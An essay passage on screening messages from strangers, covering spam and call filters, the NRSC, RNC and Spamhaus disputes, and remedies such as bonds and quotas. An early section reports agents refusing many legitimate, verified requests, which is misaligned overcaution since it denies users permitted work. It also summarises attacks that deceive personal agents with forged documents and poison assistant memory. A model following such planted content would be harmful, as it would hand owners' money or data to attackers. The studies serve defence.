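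The labels came from the manipulative AI's own plan, which no real screener would have. The researchers first tried to produce them from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49 on a similar scale), and a language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment measures how much correct labels help, but it doesn't show whether anyone can produce them. It also had no honest adviser. People who saw the labels trusted the AI's intentions much less, and they might have distrusted an honest AI just as much with the same labels.

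Another approach applies Christiano's link between producing and recognising manipulation. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) proposed an AI that predicts what a scammer would write next and shows the prediction to the user. If the sender then writes something similar, the user has a reason for suspicion that they can judge for themselves. In a survey of 78 people, those who saw predictions and a scam score classified 95.2% of conversations correctly, compared with 89.6% for those who saw neither.

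Half of the conversations were honest but resembled scams. People with the aid recognised slightly more of these as honest (93.5%, compared with 91.0% without it), so good warnings need not make people suspicious of everyone. However, the researchers wrote the scores by hand, knowing which conversations were scams, and based the predicted replies on what the scammers had said next. Like the result with the labels, this one shows how a nearly perfect detector could help its user.

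### When the screener is deceived

If an agent only warns its owner, the owner can still stop the manipulation. That safeguard may be lost when the agent answers messages and acts on them itself. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as personal agents in a simulated world of 50 applications. Across 608 tasks, an attacker posed as someone such as a relative and used forged documents, images or websites to try to obtain money or private information.

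The attacks succeeded against every model, from 7.1% of the time for Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. In a comparison on 86 scenarios, forged material led the agents to carry out more of the available checks (65.1%, up from 54.7%), yet the attacks succeeded more often (29.2%, up from 19.9%). Agents sometimes treated agreement among several sources as confirmation even though the attacker controlled all of them. A check helps only if it uses a source the attacker doesn't control, as when an Android phone checks with the bank's own app whether the bank is calling.

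Claude Opus 5, the model most resistant to attacks, also refused 32.1% of legitimate requests that verification had confirmed. MiniMax-M3, which fell for 14.3% of attacks, refused 51.2% of such requests. Extra safety rules cut GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on the Chinese-language tasks from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forged material it failed to identify as fake rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. The rules apparently made it more cautious without making it better at recognising deception, although an agent that refuses early may have less reason to comment on the forgeries. A company that advertised only the lower attack rate would leave out how often its model might refuse honest callers.

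A single deceptive message can have lasting effects if the agent remembers it. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent misleading emails to assistants with long-term memory. The misleading content entered memory in about 98% of attempts, and about 60% of the time it later resurfaced and influenced what the assistant did. Stricter rules on what to save, combined with a check on what the assistant recalls, greatly weakened the attacks and left the assistant almost as useful. A screener with a false memory that a sender is trustworthy would in effect have added that sender to its allowlist without the owner's approval.

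### Honest strangers who want to persuade

None of these tests measured how often a screener stops an honest stranger who openly wants to change the recipient's mind. The scam detectors were tested on legitimate messages, but the published results do not report attempts to persuade separately. The study by He and colleagues included legitimate requests, but an agent can verify a request in a way it cannot verify an argument. The honest advisers in the warden study were helping with a task the participant already had. Tan and colleagues used honest conversations that looked like scams, but their instructions called the honest sender a friend.

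Researchers could test this directly. They could recruit people who sincerely hold opposing views on a question such as whether a town should close a school, and have each write to recipients they have never met. An AI would write to other recipients, with instructions to win them over to one side by any means that avoided false statements. The screener would receive both sets of messages unlabeled, and the researchers would count how many sincere writers it flagged, particularly those whose views the recipient did not share. Repeating the test on questions with known answers would show whether the screener most often flags the people with the best evidence. The sincere messages would also give an estimate of the natural average that Christiano's defender lacks, at least for that question and the kinds of people who took part.

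## Who controls the screener, and to whom it answers

An AI that could always tell manipulation from honest argument would still apply rules that somebody chose. When Apple, Google or a phone company chooses them, one setting can affect millions of people. Google said in 2015 that Gmail wrongly marked under 0.05% of wanted mail as spam. If each of Gmail's three billion users gets one wanted email a day, a rate of 0.05% would hide 1.5 million of those emails daily, and most of the senders and recipients would never find out.

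The gatekeeper may also do business with the senders. Google filters marketing mail and sells advertising to many of the same companies. Firms that label calls as spam may sell other services to the callers they label. USTelecom, the American phone companies' trade association, tells its members and their analytics partners in *Best Practices Relating to Redress Requests* (2026) not to charge callers who dispute a block or advertise other products to them, presumably because some firms would be tempted to.

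A gatekeeper may be able to abuse its position without doing so. In three American disputes, senders accused a gatekeeper of unfair treatment, but in each case it was hard to establish what harm, if any, the filter had caused.

### The $500 million forecast

In July 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which raises money for Republican Senate candidates, warned in a memo that the folder for texts from unknown senders in Apple's coming iOS 26 would cost the committee more than $25 million and Republicans as a whole more than $500 million. A spokesperson called the change "voter disenfranchisement" and asked Apple to delay the release, according to Campaigns & Elections' *NRSC*. KSL's *This new Apple iOS feature could threaten Republican fundraising* reports that the committee also urged other groups to push back while there was time.

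The committee based its forecast on two figures: 70% of small donations come by text, and iPhones make up 60% of American mobile devices. If iPhone owners give as much as other people, the share of small donations that comes from texts to iPhones is

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42.

A $500 million loss then implies about $1.19 billion in small donations (500 / 0.42), assuming every dollar that iPhone owners give by text disappears. That would require every iPhone to have the folder turned on, and no owner to ever look in it or donate through an email or a website instead.

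The committee justified this by claiming that Apple would treat political texts as spam by default. Campaigns & Elections' *iOS 26 is Out Next Week. Here’s What Campaigners Should Know* explained just before the release that owners had to turn on the unknown-senders folder themselves, although a separate filter for suspected spam was on by default. iPhones had offered a version of the folder for years, and the update kept it on only for people who already used it, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 won’t actually cost political fundraisers half a billion dollars*. The mistake was easy to make. The blogger John Gruber ridiculed the memo in Daring Fireball's *Republican Election Group Is Attempting to Organize Against Text Message Filtering*, but he also thought at first that the folder would be on by default, because he had already turned it on himself.

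The forecast shrinks quickly if some owners leave the folder off. The shares in the table's lower rows are invented, because Apple does not appear to have published how many people use the folder.

| iPhone owners with the folder on | Share of their text donations lost | Loss to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All (the committee's assumption) | All | $500 million |
| All | Half | $250 million |
| One in five | Half | $50 million |
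| One in twenty | Half | $12.5 million |

Six months after the release, Nicole Schlinger reported in Campaigns & Elections' *What iOS 26 Actually Means for Campaign Calls and Texts* that people were replying to political texts and opting out of them at about the same rates as before. Schlinger runs CampaignHQ, which sells calls and texts to Republican campaigns, so she has a reason to reassure customers, and she gave no reply rates for texts. Her comparison could also miss a modest effect. If one iPhone owner in ten turned on the folder and never checked it, 6% of all recipients would stop seeing the texts, and a reply rate of 1% would fall to 0.94%, a change small enough to be hidden by ordinary differences between campaigns. But if every iPhone had hidden the texts as the committee feared, replies would have fallen by about 60%, and CampaignHQ would surely have noticed.

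Other, weaker evidence points the same way. Before the iOS 26 release, Scale to Win, another seller of campaign texts, found that the older version of the folder had no measurable effect on replies (*What You Need to Know About the iOS 26 Update*). In July 2026, Republicans had plenty of cash for the midterm elections (Quarshie 2026, *Can the GOP cash advantage boost voter turnout?*), but much of it may have come from large donors, and the party might have raised more without the folder.

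The committee had a better argument about consent. It had registered its texts with two services that vet political senders and had supplied proof that recipients had opted in. It said phone carriers respect this vetting, while Apple ignores it. Apple's *Text Message Filtering & Privacy* explains that a sender stops being unknown once the phone's owner saves the number or has replied three times. Apple also lets owners mark a sender as known in the folder itself. All of these steps happen on the phone, so someone who signed up for a campaign's texts on its website may still find them filed with messages from strangers. Still, the rule applies equally to both parties and does not depend on a message's content. WinRed, a Republican donation platform, responded by asking donors to save a contact card, which leaves the decision with each donor.

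Apple could still change the default. In Brazil and India, it already turns on a filter that may sort texts from unknown senders into transactions and promotions. If Apple did something similar in the United States, the committee's forecast would still be too high, but its complaint about power would be much stronger.

### Gmail and Republican mail

The dispute over Gmail began with better evidence. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022), researchers at North Carolina State University opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for emails from 236 campaigns in the 2020 US elections. Over five months the accounts received 318,108 emails. In the accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails as spam, but only 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook marked 95.8% of Democratic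 emails and 75.4% of Republican ones, and Yahoo also filtered more Democratic mail.

These results don't show that anyone at Google meant to favour Democrats. Gmail filtered a larger share of both parties' mail in weeks when campaigns sent more, so sending habits probably explain some of the difference. The accounts also had no real users. A real supporter opens some campaign emails and moves others out of the spam folder, and a filter can learn from both. But the study does show how much delivery depends on the email provider. A Democratic campaign's email had about a 92% chance of reaching a Gmail inbox and a 4% chance of reaching an Outlook one, although the recipient had signed up for it in both cases.

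The Republican National Committee (RNC) cited the study when it sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. The RNC said it had emailed mainly people who had recently engaged with its messages, and that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it then sent more mail. That timing is suggestive, but it would also fit a fault that Google fixed after the complaint. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, notes that the researchers objected to how the RNC used their study. Goldman, a law professor who is openly scornful of the lawsuit, thinks Republican emails may simply have looked more like spam.

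The courts never decided whether the filter was biased. The Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (January 2026) upheld the dismissal of the case, mainly because the RNC was not a Gmail user. California law requires common carriers, such as railways, to serve the public without favouritism. The judges doubted that this law covers email. Even if it did, they reasoned, filtering is a service that Google provides to Gmail's users. They also declined to impose a duty of care towards senders, because it might deter companies from filtering spam. TechFreedom, a think tank that supported Google, had argued that filtering would stop working properly if any disgruntled sender could challenge a decision in court.

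Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, focused instead on harm to Gmail's users. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, a letter to Google's parent company, Ferguson (2025) argued that users expect to hear from candidates they have chosen, so a partisan filter could be unfair or deceptive to consumers. This avoids the RNC's difficulty, but Ferguson offered no new measurements. He relied on press reports that Gmail had flagged links to WinRed as suspicious, and on comments, including one from two Republican campaign committees. Google replied that its filters apply equally regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*.

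The letter warned of a possible investigation but did not open one. Brodkin (2025) notes in *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens “American freedoms”* that the Federal Election Commission had already rejected a Republican complaint. The Ninth Circuit's decision is not a binding precedent, and Goldman expected the RNC to appeal to the Supreme Court. No court or agency appears to have found that Gmail favoured Democrats, or to have examined the filter closely enough to rule it out.

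### Three dollars from a blocklist

An older case involved Spamhaus, a British non-profit that doesn't block email itself but publishes blocklists that many mail servers use. In December 2003 it put the Illinois marketing company e360 Insight on its register of known spammers, which was for senders that at least three internet providers had dropped for breaking their terms. e360 said that no provider had ever dropped it, and that Spamhaus kept it on the register after it complained. It also accused Spamhaus of listing its business partners until they cut ties with e360.

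e360 sued for defamation and lost business. Spamhaus filed a defence, then withdrew it and stopped taking part, so e360 won by default. The trial court awarded it $11.7 million. It also barred Spamhaus from listing e360 again without clear and convincing evidence that the company had broken American law.

In *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), Judge Ripple let the default judgment stand but threw out the damages award and the injunction. Spamhaus listed companies for breaking providers' terms, not for breaking the law, and nothing in the case justified forcing it to change those criteria. The trial court had also ordered Spamhaus to post a notice that e360 was not a spammer. Ripple reasoned that the default established only that the original listing was false, and that Spamhaus might later find good evidence for a new one.

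e360 then had to prove its losses. Its estimate went from $11.7 million to $135 million, then to $122 million and finally $30 million, and the trial judge stopped believing its owner. He awarded $27,002. Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, cut that to three dollars, because e360 had shown lost revenue without showing how much of it would have been profit.

The case did not settle whether a blocklist's operator owes senders accuracy, a warning or a hearing. Spamhaus lost only because it didn't defend itself, and it paid almost nothing because e360 handled its own case so badly. It was also hard to say who was responsible for the blocking. Spamhaus published its list for free and kept no record of who used it, while the providers that blocked e360's mail relied on Spamhaus's judgement.

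e360 did no better when it sued a provider directly. In 2008 a judge held that Comcast could block mail it considered objectionable. Obeying the federal law on commercial email did not give a sender a right to delivery, according to Word to the Wise's *Judge rules in e360 v. Comcast* (2008), as long as the provider blocked in good faith. The judge relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what they carry or block. Other bulk mailers have mostly lost similar cases, as Balasubramani, in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*, explains. Section 230 is not a complete shield, though. Goldman notes that the trial court in the RNC's case rejected Google's attempt to use it, and dismissed the claims for other reasons.

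### Delivered but unseen

Emails sent to a spam folder can be counted. But if Gmail's AI Inbox mentions only ten of 60 new emails in its briefing, Google can still truthfully report that it delivered all 60, and that figure won't show that the briefing left out 50.

In *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Blake Barnes, who is in charge of the Gmail product, described several safeguards for Google's AI features. He said that Google relentlessly tests whether the AI's output matches the facts, and that Gmail cites the original messages when it answers users' questions about their mail. He expected Gmail to suggest actions for approval at first and later to send some kinds of email automatically for users who wanted that. These safeguards mainly address errors in what the AI reports. Users can check the emails it cites, but the citations don't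 help them find emails it left out.

Marketers fear being left out. In MarTech's *How Gemini in Gmail changes inbox visibility for marketers*, Lauren McGrath reports that the Gmail app now sorts promotional mail by relevance instead of date unless the user changes it, and that Google has not published its exact criteria. She also predicts that a user's interest in one shop may affect how prominently Gmail shows them another shop's emails, that Google may remove the option to sort by date, and that AI summaries may replace the preview text that senders write. McGrath works for a marketing agency, and MarTech's owner, Semrush, sells tools for getting noticed online, so both gain if companies worry about visibility. Even so, she does not expect a sudden collapse in results.

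Her guess that past engagement affects ranking is plausible, because Google lists how often a user emails someone among its signals for identifying important people. An established shop can build up engagement by sending better emails, but a stranger writing for the first time has none.

Personal ranking would also make bias harder to prove. In the 2020 study, Gmail treated the 22 untouched accounts much alike, so a few test accounts were enough to reveal a pattern. If an email's position depends on each reader's history, two people may see the same email in very different places, and researchers could learn little about either person's inbox from an account with no history.

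### Complaints and notices

Since American courts have offered senders so little, other remedies matter more. The FCC has gone furthest, by requiring phone companies to name a contact for blocking disputes, give a status update within 24 hours and, for some kinds of blocking, show customers on request which calls they blocked. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) also requires networks that block a call because of analytics to send back a standard code, 603+, that reads "Network Blocked" and includes contact details for a dispute. Earlier codes often didn't identify the company responsible. TCN, a call-centre technology company, told the FCC that tracing a single wrongful block took it 10 to 20 hours. The new details can still get lost when a call crosses older equipment.

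USTelecom asks its members to decide at least 95% of valid complaints about blocked calls within two business days, or one day for urgent calls such as fraud alerts. These targets are voluntary, and the company that blocked the call, or its analytics partner, judges the complaint. The targets also don't cover blocking that customers set up on their own phones, such as Apple's Call Screening.

If email providers had been under similar duties, the RNC might have received an explanation soon after its emails were first diverted in February 2022. Spamhaus would have had to tell e360 which three providers had dropped it, the fact most likely to settle the argument. The NRSC would have gained nothing, because it objected to a folder that iPhone owners could choose for themselves.

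A robocaller with 10,000 numbers could swamp a complaints desk by disputing every block. At ten minutes each, the replies would take more than 1,600 hours of staff time. USTelecom lets companies refuse repeated complaints when nothing has changed, and complaints about large sets of numbers when the caller has no reason to think they are blocked.

Notices carry a different risk, because spammers could use them to learn which messages failed. But spammers can already test email filters by opening free accounts and seeing where their messages land, as the North Carolina researchers did. A notice about each recipient would reveal more, such as who has a strict filter. A provider could limit that by sending authenticated senders only a daily total of failed messages. The provider would have to include small senders, who currently get no data from Google's monitoring tools.

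### Audits by outsiders

The North Carolina study was an audit that Google had not arranged, and its main weakness was that it had no real users. An auditor with access to Gmail could have taken a random sample of filtered campaign emails, asked the recipients whether they wanted them, and compared error rates for the two parties. That would have answered the question that the RNC, Ferguson and Google have argued about since 2022. In the Spamhaus case, an auditor could have checked the evidence for a sample of listings. Apple could have settled most of the iOS dispute by letting an auditor publish the share of iPhone owners who turned on the folder.

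The audit would have to compare errors, not the amount of mail blocked. Suppose recipients don't want 60% of one party's emails and 20% of the other's. A perfect filter would block the first party's emails at three times the rate of the second's. If regulators required equal blocking rates, the party that sent more junk would get more of it delivered, and both parties would have a reason to send more. Commercial spammers could likewise claim that Gmail discriminates against their industry.

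Spammers could also learn from an audit that described the filter's rules in detail, but they would learn much less from published error rates for different kinds of sender. An AI briefing would need a different audit, in which volunteers read all of their mail for a week and mark what the briefing should have mentioned.

### A choice of filters

Competition would reduce the gatekeeper's power more directly. Apple already lets iPhone owners choose another company's text filter. If Gmail did the same, a Republican who wanted all campaign emails could pick a filter that delivered them, and the RNC would have to persuade its supporters, instead of Google, to let its emails through. Choice would have helped the NRSC less, since iPhone owners could already leave the folder off. e360's recipients had no such choice, because their internet providers decided whether to use Spamhaus.

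The evidence on defaults suggests that most people would never switch filters, so the company that picks the default would keep most of its power. A rival filter must also have access to the messages it screens. Apple warns that people who choose another company's text filter are subject to that company's terms and privacy practices. A fraudster could offer a free filter that reads its users' messages and lets his own through, or persuade a victim on the phone to install one. Apple and Google could vet the filters they allow, which would reduce this danger but give them back some control over who competes with them.

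### A duty to the user

Lawmakers could also impose a duty of loyalty, which would require whoever runs a screener to put its users' interests ahead of its own, much as a trustee must for a beneficiary. Google would then break the law if it hid a shop's emails to make the shop buy advertising, even if its terms of service allowed the practice. Both the Ninth Circuit and Ferguson described filtering as something Google does for its users, which fits such a duty.

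A duty to recipients would not have saved the RNC's lawsuit, because the RNC was a sender. But a Gmail user who had signed up for Republican emails and kept finding them in spam could have sued, and the court might then have had to ask why they were there. The duty would have applied more naturally to the internet providers of e360's recipients than to Spamhaus, which had no relationship with those recipients. Apple could easily have defended an optional folder, but it would have had more trouble defending the delay that the NRSC wanted for the sake of fundraisers.

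Spammers could exploit the duty by paying account holders to swear that they wanted the mail. Companies that feared such claims might filter less, as the Ninth Circuit worried they would under a duty to senders. The law could limit this by requiring evidence that a company's own interests had influenced the filter, so an honest mistake about one message would not be enough. Outsiders would find that hard to prove, so the duty would work best with audits.

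None of this would require a loyal screener to admit strangers. If an owner expects nothing from unknown senders, a screener that blocks them all may serve that owner well, and only the strangers would have reason to complain.

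## How a stranger could earn a hearing

The blocking rule has so far counted only what the recipient loses. A wrong block also costs the sender something: the courier has to drive the parcel back, and a job applicant misses the job. If W is the sender's loss, wrongly blocking a message costs the two of them V + W, and a rule that counts both losses blocks only when

p > (V + W) / (V + W + L).

With L at $900 and V at $100, the recipient's own threshold is 0.10. If a wrongly blocked sender also loses $200, the threshold that counts both is 300 / 1,200, or 0.25. Take a call with a 15% chance of being a scam. Delivering it costs $135 on average, while blocking it costs the recipient $85 and the sender $170. The recipient is $50 better off blocking the call, but the two together are $120 worse off. (The rule gives no weight to what a scammer gains.)

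A private filter can be too strict even if it makes no mistakes. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, consider an imaginary filter that always knows what its owner wants. It would block a message that wastes $1 of the recipient's time even if the message was worth $50 to the sender, who would gladly have paid for that time. Filters also discourage people from writing. If a message takes $5 of effort and only one in five gets through, nobody will send one that is worth less than $25 to them, so recipients miss some they would have liked. When sending is free, however, people send too many messages because they pay nothing for the reader's time.

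### Paying with computing time

One early idea was to require computation from senders. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle built from the message, the time and the recipient's address. Solving it might take ten seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Solving one puzzle doesn't help with the next, so a million messages need a million solutions. People on the recipient's list of friends would skip the puzzle. Legitimate bulk senders could pay an authority for a shortcut, and the authority could pass the fee on to recipients. Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, works in a similar way without an authority.

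Puzzles suit poor and anonymous senders better than most alternatives because they require no money, bank account or name, but they favour people with fast computers. Laurie and Clayton noted in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004) that a puzzle that takes a good PC ten seconds could take a handheld device an hour, although puzzles that depend on memory speed narrow the gap to about four to one.

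Their main objection was that spammers use other people's computers. They assumed that every email outside mailing lists would carry a puzzle, and that spammers controlled a million hijacked machines. Keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. An average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, but many people send their mail in bursts, and records from a large British internet provider suggested that the equivalent hourly limit would delay 13% of legitimate users.

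That objection is weaker if only strangers have to solve puzzles, because few people write to even 20 strangers a day. Fraud is a harder problem, because each attempt can earn far more than a puzzle costs. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, a computer cost about $1 a day to run, so a six-minute puzzle would cost less than half a cent. A scam that takes $900 from a victim and succeeds once in a thousand attempts earns 90 cents per attempt. The puzzle would make spam unprofitable for someone who earned 0.005 cents a message, but it would barely reduce the fraudster's profit.

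John Levine, who writes about email policy, reported on CircleID that Dwork had agreed hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. Clayton (2017), in *Why SPAM exists in 2017*, wrote that Bill Gates had also believed puzzles would work, and attributed their failure to the greater resources of "the bad guys".

### Putting money at risk

Loder and colleagues proposed an attention bond instead. The recipient sets a price in advance, and a stranger must put up that sum to have a first message delivered. After reading the message, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. People the recipient already knows put up nothing. Christiano's deposits rely on the same idea, that senders usually know whether their message is honest while a screener has to guess.

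In the earlier tailored scam example, each attempt written by a language model cost 50 cents and worked one time in a hundred, so anyone with more than $50 to lose was worth targeting. Suppose recipients keep 90% of fraudsters' bonds and 4% of honest strangers' bonds.

| Bond | Average cost to an honest sender | Average cost of a scam attempt | Smallest sum worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.50 | $50 |
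| $5 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $500 |
| $55 | $2.20 | $50.00 | $5,000 |

A $55 bond would restore the cut-off that applied when people had to write tailored scams by hand, and would cost honest senders little on average. But a fraudster with money to put up can still profit from richer targets. If the target could lose $38,500, the average loss reported by older Americans, an attempt brings in $385 on average and costs $50. The bond would have to exceed about $427 to make such an attempt unprofitable, and few honest strangers would risk that much on a message.

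The 90% figure is also optimistic for investment fraud. A fraudster who opens with friendly conversation will usually get the bond back, because the victim has nothing to complain about until months later. Holding every bond for six months would catch more of these fraudsters, but it would also tie up honest people's money for that long.

Recipients might set the bond too high. In Loder and colleagues' model, the bond best for sender and recipient together equals the average net cost of a message to the recipient. The bond best for the recipient alone also depends on how much senders will pay. Suppose the average stranger's message costs the recipient $1 more than it is worth to them, a message's net value to its sender is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $9, and recipients keep every bond. A $1 bond is best overall, and 89% of senders still write. The recipient does best by charging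 $5, which drives away more than half of senders. Loder and colleagues thought that recipients who wanted a good reputation, or who competed for senders' attention, would give bonds back. They also discussed sending forfeited bonds to a charity, which would remove the temptation to keep them.

Levine also objected in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on his blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, that two dollars was a large part of a week's spending money for someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account. He expected criminals to lure people into writing to them and then keep the bonds. He estimated that attaching bonds to one email in a hundred would create about a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal then handled. Lim's *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008) warned that hijacked computers could also defeat bonds, presumably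 because attackers would spend the owners' money. Since most payments leave a record, a whistleblower might not dare to post a bond.

Experiments with paid email are scarce. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Kraut and others in which charging for email made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. But recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was valuable, so they may still not read a message that a stranger paid to send.

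The messaging service Telegram has since tried something close to a bond. In March 2025, *Star Messages, Pinned Gifts, Verification Platform 2.0, and More* announced that paying subscribers could charge people outside their contacts for messages. Recipients can exempt particular people or groups. They can also refund a sender with one tap, but otherwise the sender loses the money. Telegram's *Paid messages* explains that the charge applies to every message, not just the first, and that Telegram takes a commission. Telegram advertises the feature partly as a way to earn from popularity, so it has little reason to encourage low prices. The feature suits a celebrity with thousands of admirers better than a pensioner whom a few honest strangers might want to reach.

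### Showing a name

A sender who shows a verified name risks their reputation instead of money. The FCC has proposed showing verified names on calls with the top STIR/SHAKEN grade, a practice known as branded calling. The carrier where a call starts would check the name. Mintz's *FCC Proposes New Rules for Call Branding and Caller ID Verification* reports that the commission also asked whether phones should show a company's logo or the purpose of the call.

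NCLC and its allies warned about rented numbers and about carriers that knowingly give false grades, and they wanted the FCC to deal with both problems before building on the system. Reputation deters fraud only if it follows the fraudster. If he can drop a number when complaints arrive and rent another the next day, he loses almost nothing when the first number gets a bad reputation.

When anyone can easily get a new identity, honest newcomers suffer too. Loder and colleagues cite work by Friedman and Resnick showing that newcomers must then "pay their dues". If a community trusted every newcomer, cheats would keep coming back under new identities. Honest strangers are therefore distrusted partly because dishonest people can easily pose as strangers.

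Other parts of the proposal would make it harder for some callers to get through. In *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), the FCC proposed marking calls from abroad and requiring carriers to consider foreign origin when they use analytics to block calls. A man in Lagos who calls an American cousin he has never met would start at a disadvantage. NCLC supported a related proposal to stop foreign callers from displaying American numbers, because people want to know whether American law can reach the caller. This proposal seems fair, since it targets false locations without making a foreign location grounds for blocking. But neither measure helps a caller with good reason to hide her name, who would have to reveal it or seem more suspicious than before.

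### Showing that the sender is human

Proof of personhood would let a sender show that a real person is behind an account, and a well-designed version could do this without revealing the sender's name. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that if fake documents and videos defeat other checks, Google or Facebook could vouch for people whose accounts have a long record of normal activity. That would do little for a teenager or a refugee with a new account, and it would give two large companies a say in who counts as a person. The blog also treats bots as less of a worry than companies and governments using them as an excuse to invade privacy.

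Proof that a sender is human doesn't show that the sender is honest, and fraud gangs have plenty of people. Its main benefit is that a service can limit how many strangers each person contacts. Suppose everyone gets one credential, good for contacting five strangers a day, and a gang can rent credentials from poor people for $1 a day each. Each attempt then costs the gang an extra 20 cents. In the earlier example, this would raise the smallest sum worth pursuing only from $50 to $70. A stricter limit or a higher rent would help more, but people short of money would still be the most likely to rent out their credentials, and they would then lose their own chance to write to strangers.

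### Introductions

Strangers have long gained a hearing by knowing someone the recipient knows. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and hears from many people hoping to win his support, mostly engages with people he knows personally, people connected to a community he trusts, and people who have already said something interesting. Telegram has automated part of this check. When someone outside the user's contacts writes for the first time, the app shows any groups they share, the sender's country, when the account was opened, and when its name or photo last changed. The user can then judge the stranger without reading a long explanation or relying on a score.

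As the LinkedIn experiment suggested, letting in friends of friends might keep much of the benefit of hearing from strangers. But fraudsters can join groups, and someone who hijacks an account gains all its owner's connections. An introduction is safer if the mutual friend vouches for the sender, because the friend then has a reason to check.

Introductions are free, but they are the worst option for people without connections. Someone new to a country may know nobody who can vouch for them, and the same may be true of a tenant who wants to warn their landlord's other tenants. If everyone relied on introductions, the closed communities that Shlegeris described would be easier to maintain, because outsiders would need a friend inside to speak to anyone there.

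### Rules for other people's agents

When personal agents handle first contact, their owners can set the rules of access in advance. In *SAGA*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built a system in which people register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and state which other agents may contact them. To reach Ben's agent, Ann's agent requests a one-time key from the Provider, which issues it only if Ben's policy allows the contact. Ben's agent then issues a pass with an expiry date and a request limit, and the two agents communicate directly until the pass runs out.

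This limits the damage from an agent that turns hostile after gaining access. In tests on tasks such as scheduling meetings and filing expense reports, the system added little delay and did not make the agents less useful. But the tests did not measure whether an honest stranger could get through. If Ben's policy names only his colleagues, Ann's agent gets no key, even if she has a good reason to write. A fraudster could get a key by persuading Ben to add him to the policy.

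The system depends on two gatekeepers, an outside identity service and the Provider. The identity service has to confirm that each user is human, so people who cannot pass its check cannot register an agent. The Provider doesn't carry the conversations, but it sees who tries to contact whom, so Ben could hide his name from Ann's agent more easily than from the Provider.

### Keeping a narrow opening

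Recipients could also let a few strangers through without asking for proof. The most familiar way is a folder for suspect messages that the recipient can still read, as Apple and Gmail provide. In the earlier example, holding an honest message cost the recipient $20. If it also costs the sender $40, the threshold that counts both costs is 60 / 960, or about 0.06, compared with 0.25 for outright blocking. Messages that fall between the two thresholds belong in the folder. The calculation assumes that people look in the folder, and many don't.

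When a filter delivers a message with a warning, the recipient doesn't have to check a separate folder to find it. Carriers and Google Messages already use warnings, but a label like "Scam Likely" can hurt an honest caller almost as much as a block. Telegram's page of facts about a new sender may do less harm, because it doesn't include a judgment about whether the sender is a scammer. Nobody appears to have compared how the two approaches affect honest strangers.

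Services can also limit how many people a sender approaches. 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies* describes a test that Meta, WhatsApp's owner, planned in October 2025. Each account would get a monthly allowance of messages to people who had not replied. Three unanswered messages to one person would count as three against the allowance, and a reply would restore them. The limit would have little effect on a poor or unconnected person who writes to a few people, but it could hinder a job applicant who writes to dozens of busy employers. A reader of MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) objected that spammers would open more accounts.

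WhatsApp already sets quotas for businesses. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits* (2025), a new business starts with a messaging limit of 250, which can rise in steps to 2,000, 10,000 and 100,000 before being removed. To move up automatically, the business must send messages that WhatsApp rates highly and have used at least half its limit in the past week. Businesses can also qualify for the step to 2,000 by verifying their identity, according to Meta's *Messaging Limits*. These rules favour companies that send a lot, much as email reputation does, but 250 is enough for most small senders to make themselves known.

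A quota could instead protect the recipient, who might agree to hear from three strangers a day. The screener would discard the messages most likely to be harmful and draw three of the rest at random. Unlike an auction, a draw gives a student in Ghana the same chance as a company. If 20 messages remain after the first cut, each has a 15% chance of getting through. If a fraudster adds 180 plausible messages, that chance falls to 1.5%, so the draw needs a limit of one entry per person. Proof of personhood might be enough to enforce that limit, even if it is too weak to show that a sender is honest.

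The recipient might still lose slightly by taking part. With the original 20 messages, three random picks include on average 0.75 honest ones, worth $75 at $100 each, and 2.25 scams. If one scam in a thousand succeeds and takes $38,500, the scams cost the recipient about $87. The recipient therefore loses about $12 a day, while the honest senders gain $150. A $6 bond, forfeited by 90% of the scammers and 4% of the honest senders, would roughly cover the recipient's loss, but it would shut out people who could not pay.

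There seems to be no published trial of such a draw. A small one would be cheap to run in a mail program, with the chosen messages labelled as coming from strangers and their links disabled. Because the screener picks the messages at random, the recipients' verdicts would also show what share of the messages it normally hides were worth reading, a figure that ordinary filters cannot supply.
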